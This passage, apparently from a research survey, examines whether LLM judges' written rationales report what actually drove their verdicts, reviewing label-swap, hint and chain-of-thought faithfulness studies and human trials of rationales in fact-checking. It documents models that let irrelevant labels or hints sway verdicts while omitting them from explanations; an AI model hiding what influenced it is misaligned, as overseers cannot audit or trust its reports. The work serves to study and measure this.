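These models are old, and the puzzles have no source document. But the result suggests that the usefulness of a correction field is limited by the evaluator's ability to locate the error, which FINAL's models also struggled to do. The benefit also depends on how many texts need correcting. On one task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that rewriting would raise accuracy to 68.6% if 50% of the original answers were right, but lower it to 92.8% if 99% were. An operator whose summaries are mostly accurate could therefore make them worse by applying every proposed correction automatically.

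## Whether the rationale reports what drove the verdict

Reading a rationale can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers change a detail in the prompt that should make no difference, such as a label giving the author's age, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the rationale mentions that detail.

### Swapping labels between two answers

*The Silent Judge* applies this method to judges that pick the better of two texts. It uses 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Below each pair, the prompt adds a sentence about each text, for example that one was written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge returns its choice and then a brief reason. A second run swaps the two labels and changes nothing else.

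The method measures how far the swap moves the judge's choices (the *verdict shift rate*) and the share of written reasons that mention the label (the *cue acknowledgement rate*).

On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. The paper defines this rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so the difference gives only the minimum share. The same totals could come from as few as 30 flipped pairs or as many as 86.

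A judge with only two options would have picked one of them without any labels, so in each flipped pair exactly one of the two verdicts is due to the labels. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 200 verdicts were therefore due to the labels. If GPT-4o had reported this every time, its acknowledgement rate would have been at least 15%, half the shift rate, but it was zero.

The table gives the shift towards the first-named label, in percentage points.

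| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over unknown author | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown author | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o also moved 18 points towards answers labelled as written by a human expert rather than an unknown author. The smallest shifts could easily be due to chance, since a 4-point shift may come from just four pairs, but all of them go in the same direction. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, and both instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

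A date is sometimes relevant, because a medical explanation from 1950 may well be outdated and a judge could have a good reason to prefer a newer one. That might justify the shift on ELI5, but it doesn't explain why the date never appears in the stated reasons.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts on dates are identical in the two papers, so the later one probably reuses some of the earlier runs and is not a fully independent replication.

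On ELI5, four of the six judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B) never acknowledged the date. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. The date affected these two no less, with shifts of 37 and 32 points, but people reading their reasons had a chance to notice its influence.

This openness nearly vanished on the short stories. Each cell below gives the shift in percentage points, then the acknowledgement rate in per cent.

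| Judge, on LitBench | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16, 0 | 16, 0 | 8, 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9, 1 | 7, 0 | 19, 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31, 0 | 45, 1.5 | 35, 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29, 5 | 25, 0 | 74, 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71, 0 | 25, 0 | 65, 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14, 0 | 11, 0 | 46, 5.5 |

In all 18 cells the acknowledgement rate is less than half the shift, so every judge failed to mention the label when explaining some of the verdicts that the label had changed. Qwen3-235B mentioned education most often, but its rate of 13% is far below the 37% that a 74-point shift would require.

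Judges can also mention a label that had no visible effect. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5 and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, though their verdicts shifted by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the shift rate. The judges treated gender as they should treat an irrelevant label. They never mentioned it, and their verdicts shifted only slightly, in both directions.

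### What carries over to checking against a source

These judges compared two texts without a source and had to pick one. When two stories are about equally good, almost anything can change the choice. A fact-checker usually has a passage that settles the question, so its verdicts should change less often, and a date is unlikely to change 30% of them. The prompt also asked judges, after they had chosen, why the chosen response was better, which they could take as a question about the text alone.

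But a fact-checking evaluator can also give a fluent, specific reason for a verdict that something else decided. Real prompts contain labels like these too, since an evaluation script may include a file name, a date or the name of the model that wrote the summary.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports the test closest to fact-checking, in which the judges could see the source document. Five small open models compared two summaries of the document, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document. In most of the tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right answer was a tie.

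Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The first calls for a verdict with a short explanation. The second lists criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, to consider before deciding. The third requires the judge to write notes on each criterion with exact quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without adding or changing any evidence.

| | Verdict, then explanation | Criteria first | Quotations first |
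|---|---|---|---|
| Called unlabelled paraphrases a tie | Almost never | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shifted towards a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

In the test behind the second row, the judges first saw the two labels swapped, then learned the true ones. They changed far fewer verdicts when they had to quote first. Their frequent ties could explain part of that, but judges with the criteria prompt also declared many ties and still changed about 80% of their verdicts. The criteria alone even made judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a longer text looks more complete.

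Quoting before deciding therefore seems to protect a verdict as well as document it. The evidence is thin, though, because the judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the paper gives no margins of error, and the quotations are not the only difference between the third prompt and the others.

Labels also affected explanations when they didn't affect verdicts. When Mistral-7B gave the same verdict with and without misleading labels, about 43% of its explanations used language that matched the label. The rate was 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 10% for the other three models.

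### Evidence from chains of thought

Research on chains of thought began with the same method. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces it to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question the same but cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

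For the 175-billion-parameter model, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without reasoning, so it had little need for reasoning there. On most tasks, larger models also relied less on their reasoning. A strong evaluator may likewise reach its verdict on an easy claim before it writes its rationale.

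Reasoning can also determine an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, accuracy was 42% without reasoning and 43% with it, yet the answers depended more on the reasoning than in any other task except algebra. So if an evaluator is equally accurate when prompted with and without a rationale, it may still be using the rationale to reach its verdict.

Lanham and colleagues' tests can show that a model's reasoning affects its answer, but not that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the answer. For reasoning models, the best-known test of whether it does is a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young summarises. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than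 those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not necessarily a more honest one.

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5%.

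These rates can be safely compared only within a single study, so they don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints. The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are detected. A second detection method put the overall rate at 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%.

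### What reaches the visible answer

A structured rationale is part of the answer, and many users never see the chain of thought behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint and searched both the chain of thought and the answer for words related to that hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
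| Chain of thought leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. At the other extreme, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its chain of thought but left it out of its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

The real gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The search counted common words like "source" and "evaluation" as mentions, and these are likely to appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so a short answer had little room to mention a hint. An evaluator that has to fill in an explanation field might disclose more. Still, an operator who can read the chain of thought is more likely to find an irrelevant influence there than in the rationale.

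More recent models still follow hints without mentioning them. In July 2026, Dhoot tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could usually answer correctly. When the question's metadata contained a wrong answer, every model chose that answer, without mentioning the metadata, more often than it would have by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

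How often a model followed the hint didn't track how often it omitted the hint from its rationales. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often but omitted it about as often as average, while GPT-5.5 omitted it most often but followed it only moderately often. A low shift rate therefore doesn't guarantee that rationales will disclose the hint, and a judge that often discloses a hint may also often follow it.

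Dhoot also tested hints that took some working out, such as a sum whose result pointed to the wrong answer. Models rarely followed these hints, and when they did, they usually showed the calculation. A label like "written by an expert" requires no calculation, so a model can easily use it without mentioning it.

### Whether leaving out a cue makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. No short text can list everything that influenced a model, and one that omits a hint may still report other influences accurately.

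Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models. The hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results. When they replaced these chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. In those cases, the reasoning had therefore contributed to the answer, although it never mentioned the hint.

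They also found that a hint can affect the verdict by changing the evaluator's reasoning. Suppose a summary is labeled as a trainee's work, so the evaluator reads it more critically, finds a wrong date and rejects it. The explanation correctly gives the date as the reason for the rejection, but it doesn't mention the label, without which the evaluator would have missed the error.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that single chains of thought are merely incomplete. But 16 samples would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶) even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally sees one rationale. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples hardly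 raised the figure.

The objection is fair as a point about definitions, since it would be odd to call the explanation in the trainee example false. But an omission can do as much harm as a falsehood to someone auditing the evaluator, because the auditor still doesn't learn that the label affected how thoroughly the evaluator looked for errors.

### Checking the content instead of the cause

Even if a rationale doesn't report what drove the verdict, a reader can still check it against the source. If GPT-4 had rejected the Mary Berry summary because of a label, its remark about the wrong pronoun would still have been correct, and an editor could have fixed the pronoun. A reader can't check a rationale for judging short stories this way, because no document can confirm that one story is clearer than another.

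The reply is largely right for a single flagged text but works less well when the evidence is mixed. In Xu's example about face masks, one passage refuted the claim and another qualified it. A label could determine which passage the evaluator quotes, and the quotation would be genuine either way. The reader would have to search the source for the other passage to notice the omission.

The reply fails for a set of texts, because readers check the errors an evaluator reports but not the ones it leaves out. Suppose an evaluator checks 200 summaries, half labelled human-written and half labelled machine-written, and reads the ones labelled machine-written more strictly.

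| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 100 |
| Summaries with an error | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged, with a correct explanation | 10 | 18 |
| Errors passed over | 10 | 2 |

All 28 explanations are correct when compared with the source. Yet someone who relied on them would conclude that the machine makes almost twice as many errors as people do, when the two groups are equally accurate. Ten faulty summaries in the first group would also go out uncorrected. Checking the 28 explanations more carefully would not reveal either problem.

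Removal tests that delete the quoted passage wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the verdict on each flagged summary may depend on the passage even if the label determines how often the evaluator finds such passages.

Swapping the labels and running the evaluator again would reveal their influence on the verdict, without any need for rationales. Deleting the labels from the prompt is even simpler. Both remedies require the operator to know which cue to suspect. A faithful rationale would be most valuable for cues nobody has thought to test, such as a phrase that happens to make an evaluator lenient.

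### Training models to report what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models directly to report what drove their answers. They start with a question, insert a word or a biased hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record whether the model's answer changes. In one example, the question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change the model's answer from helpfulness to taking credit, in which case a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

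The reward compares two yes-or-no values. Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion:

r = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise

The model earns the reward for mentioning an insertion that mattered or for leaving out one that didn't. The training examples are split evenly between the two kinds, so always mentioning the insertion would earn no more than never mentioning it. FaithLens's reward depends instead on another model's verdict, and Cheah and colleagues argue that rewards of this kind may teach a model to hide its biases.

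They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets. One of these, e-SNLI, resembles fact-checking because the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The score is the correlation between influence (*I*) and mention (*M*), which is 1 for perfect disclosure and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. After reinforcement learning, the scores for inserted words were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the models mentioned half of the insertions, mention and influence would agree in about 77% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

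For biased hints, the paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607. It gives the same two numbers for a different experiment, in which fine-tuning taught the models to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error. The fine-tuned models learned to answer that yes-or-no question but still did not mention the influence in their explanations. Some even wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision.

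The ability carried over to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.178 on biased hints. Training on hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator because the influences that matter most are the ones its developers didn't anticipate.

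The method has other weaknesses. Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions changed the answers, so the reward may be based on decisions that the trained model would no longer make. Explanations also became shorter, particularly when they mentioned no influence, which could leave a reader with less to check. The reward also covers only the explanation, so a model could earn all of it while following the teacher's opinion as often as before, as long as its explanations mentioned that influence.

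Two other projects train on different signals. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict the first model's answer to an altered question, so the reward isn't tied to mentioning one particular cue. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) first identifies a word that influenced the model's answer, then builds a training explanation around that word. These explanations are only approximations, because nobody has a set of fully faithful ones to train on.

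## What people gain from reading the rationale

Researchers have tested whether rationales help readers by giving people a verdict, an explanation, the evidence or some combination of these, and counting how often they reach the right answer.

### Eighty people checking claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers decided whether claims were true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others. Each worker belonged to one of five groups of 16 and judged 20 claims, half of them true.

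GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, wrote the explanations using the ten Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked highest. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| What participants saw | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation, including a verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% |
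| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and GPT-3.5's accuracy.)

Explanations helped about as much as passages did, and people needed only 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, below the 49% people managed with no help. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have grown suspicious. Many wrote that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

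People who resisted a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

People's accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when GPT-3.5 was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations help more than passages once a model is right more than about 70% of the time. If a model were right 95% of the time and its remaining errors were no harder to notice, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. They would score 95% by accepting every verdict without reading the explanation. Accepting every verdict would already have been better in 2023, when people who read the explanations scored 74% and GPT-3.5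 scored 78%.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both that each claim was true and that it was false, and showed one group both explanations. Compared with a single explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. Since GPT-3.5 was usually right, people did worse overall with both explanations.

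The two-sided format works only if the false argument looks weaker, and sometimes it did. When told to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, GPT-3.5 argued that the planet's 14 moons contradicted the claim. In other cases it invented evidence. To support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, it stated that Wikipedia ranked him third, when he was fifth. Readers with just the two arguments could only have guessed which one contained the made-up number.

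Another group saw both the passages and the single explanation. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offered no benefit over passages alone, but with 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed one. The combined group seems to have had the highest overall accuracy of the five. However, it took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation saved no time, and it was less accurate than the passages-only group on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong.

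In the study, explanations and verdicts always appeared together, so some of the harm from wrong explanations may have come from the verdicts themselves.

### With the evidence one click away

A newer experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), gave every group the same verdicts but different explanations. The 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third only a sentence restating the verdict and score.

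In a pilot, people asked to decide whether a claim was true mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
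| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The gap between the first two rows, which measures how well people distinguished good verdicts from bad ones, was 37 to 39 points in all three groups. Explanations did reduce how much evidence people opened, so for this task, reading an explanation and less of the evidence worked about as well as reading more of the evidence without one.

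This differs from the 2023 result partly because the comparison differs. Warren and colleagues added an explanation to a verdict that everyone could see, and wrong verdicts did not become more persuasive. In the 2023 study, only the group that received an explanation with the passages saw a verdict, so the drop from 54% to 43% between these groups on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong could be due to the verdict. The 2026 participants also had only two documents to read, instead of ten passages averaging 188 words. But they still accepted about a third of the wrong verdicts despite having the evidence, and the study included only four claims with wrong verdicts, so other claims might give different results.

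Where the evidence is placed seems to matter a great deal. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked on an AI system's source links only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the study, participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were small.

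Participants also complained that the documents did not name their publishers. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and took statistics as a good sign. A number in an evaluator's quotation could have the same effect, even if it is irrelevant to the claim.

### An explanation compared with a bare verdict

The most important comparison for a structured rationale is between a verdict alone and the same verdict with an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) made this comparison using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly.

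| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanation accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. They were also the only group that did better than the model alone. People who saw only the answer would have scored more than 11 points higher if they had always copied it.

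The gain is much larger than in the fact-checking studies, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. The 2023 participants who saw only an explanation had nothing to test it against. A structured rationale shown next to its source should be closer to the LSAT case, provided the source is short enough to read. Even on the LSAT questions, people missed more than half of the model's errors.

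### The formats people prefer

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts for presenting a model's reasoning on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual questions in all six layouts, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of the same solution.

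| Format | Preferred by | Correct solutions flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most liked rationales that gave a plan and then a solution, but they found far more of the errors when the rationale was written as plain steps. They chose ordered subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, but they also most often reported nonexistent errors in that format.

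The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each format received only about 50 judgments, divided between correct and altered solutions. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could reflect 2 false alarms in 26 judgments and 5 in 24. The difference in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance. The factual questions are closest to fact-checking because they come with passages to read, but for these questions Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two formats, subproblems and templates. None of the six formats has separate fields for a quotation or a correction, so the study can't show whether those fields help. The study does give good reason to distrust ratings of how useful a rationale seems, including the students' votes for FaithLens.

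### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Most participants in these studies were crowdworkers or students. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten professionals, including fact-checkers in Poland, Zimbabwe and India and an investigative journalist in Ukraine. The interviewees wanted explanations that would let them repeat the check, with the steps from evidence to verdict, references to specific evidence, and a clear account of where the system is uncertain or lacks information.

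A quotation field meets fact-checkers' request for specific evidence. Their request for steps they can follow is harder to meet, because the steps an evaluator lists may not be how it reached its verdict, though a fact-checker who can repeat them may not mind. Fact-checkers also want to be told about information gaps, and many rationales have no field for these. An evaluator that finds nothing in the source usually leaves the quotation empty, but a fact-checker would want to know where it looked.

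Meeting these requests may not make anyone more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists. They also cite a test in which journalists found only 58% of an automated tool's evidence sentences relevant to the claim. A professional given evidence that poor might reasonably prefer to start the check from scratch.

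### Models that read another model's reasoning

Another model may also read a rationale, for example when a second evaluator reviews the first one's work. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave LLM judges a question and another model's answer, with or without the chain of thought behind it. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. They had no source to check and could not reason before replying.

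The table shows how often judges accepted wrong answers to factual questions, first without the reasoning and then with it. The percentages are shares of the wrong answers, recalculated from published figures that are shares of all answers.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% to 92% | 34% to 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% to 86% | 23% to 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% to 29% | 17% to 87% |
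| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% to 23% | 18% to 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% to 8% | 12% to 63% |

Reasoning from the small model Qwen3-8B misled the small judges, while two of the three stronger judges used it to catch more errors. For example, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957, the right year. A strong judge could take that as a warning. But with this reasoning, Claude also rejected 44% of correct answers, up from 9%.

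Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, misled every judge. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.0% when it saw only the answers to 55.8% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Using a capable judge therefore gives limited protection when the rationale comes from an equally capable model.

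One experiment tested whether fluency itself persuaded judges by adding four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate as a judge fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. These judges were therefore partly grading how well the reasoning read. The same sentences had a smaller effect on most judges when placed at the end of the chain.

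More agreement can also hide the problem. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% of the time with it. The increase came from accepting 99% of the answers, 94% of which happened to be correct.

An evaluator should be harder to persuade when it can check what it reads against a source. Still, the result adds to the doubt about FaithLens's explanation reward, which uses Llama 3.1 8B as its weak reader, because that model accepted nearly everything that came with reasoning in this experiment.

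### Finding mistakes in dataset labels

Explanations have been most clearly useful for auditing datasets, where a person can check each reported error against the source. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4's explanations to audit AggreFact, a benchmark of news summaries. GPT-4 had rejected 101 summaries that the dataset labelled as consistent with their articles. An annotator read its explanations and found that 80 of them at least partly identified a real error, which meant that at least 6% of the benchmark's labels were wrong.

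Peisakhovsky and colleagues used the same idea to build FINAL. They told GPT-4o to suggest as many errors as possible, even doubtful ones, and then reviewed its suggestions by hand. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto's annotators had labelled consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors.

It was unclear whether some suggestions were right. In one case, the summary said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the space station, while the article said only that it was time for him to leave. The researchers dropped 181 summaries because of cases like this, and only 284 of the 500 kept their "consistent" label. Two people independently reviewed the suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them.

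The audit could only add errors that GPT-4o suggested. Since GPT-4o often overlooks true statements that the source doesn't contain, FINAL may still be missing errors of that kind.

A third audit used no explanations. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four models label texts with a single token, 0 or 1, and averaged the probabilities over four prompts. Where the result differed from the original label, two of the researchers labelled the text again without seeing either label. They found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

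Based on the published rates, about 84 of 182 disagreements (46%) were mistakes in the original labels, compared with 79% of GPT-4's flags in AggreFact. When the models' confidence was above 95%, the share rose to more than two thirds. The two experts initially agreed on only 76% of the texts they labelled and had to discuss the rest. People probably agree more easily on whether one specific objection is right than on whether a whole text is supported, though the datasets and models differ too much for a firm comparison.

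An annotator who reads a fluent explanation first may be persuaded by it, as the crowdworkers of 2023 were. Hiding the models' output from these experts avoided that risk. Nahum and colleagues could also find mistakes in both directions, including supported texts that the dataset had labelled as unsupported, whereas the AggreFact audit looked only at summaries that GPT-4 had rejected.

### Flagged texts and passed texts

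That restriction had a practical reason. When an evaluator reports that a summary gives the wrong age for Neil Armstrong and quotes the article, a reader can confirm the error in seconds, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the summary. If the evaluator reports no error, the reader has to find support for every statement in the summary before agreeing. Laban and colleagues note that, for this reason, a verdict of "consistent" still needs manual verification.

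Checking a fail can also mean reading the whole source, if the summary failed for including something the source never mentions. An evaluator could make a pass easier to check by quoting support for each statement, but a long summary would need many quotations, and a qualification elsewhere in the source could still change the verdict.

Reviewing the rationales for flagged summaries removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and that an evaluator flags 70 of those along with 90 correct ones. A careful reviewer who reads the 160 rationales can clear all 90 false alarms, which raises precision from 44% to 100%. Recall stays at 70%, because the other 30 errors are among the 840 summaries the evaluator didn't flag.

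The 2023 participants needed 2.5 minutes per summary when they had passages. At that rate, reviewing the flagged summaries would take less than seven hours. Reading the rest would take 35 hours and reveal about one error in every 28 summaries. Few operators would pay for that, but they could read a random sample of the passed summaries to estimate how many errors remain. A sample of 100 should contain three or four errors.
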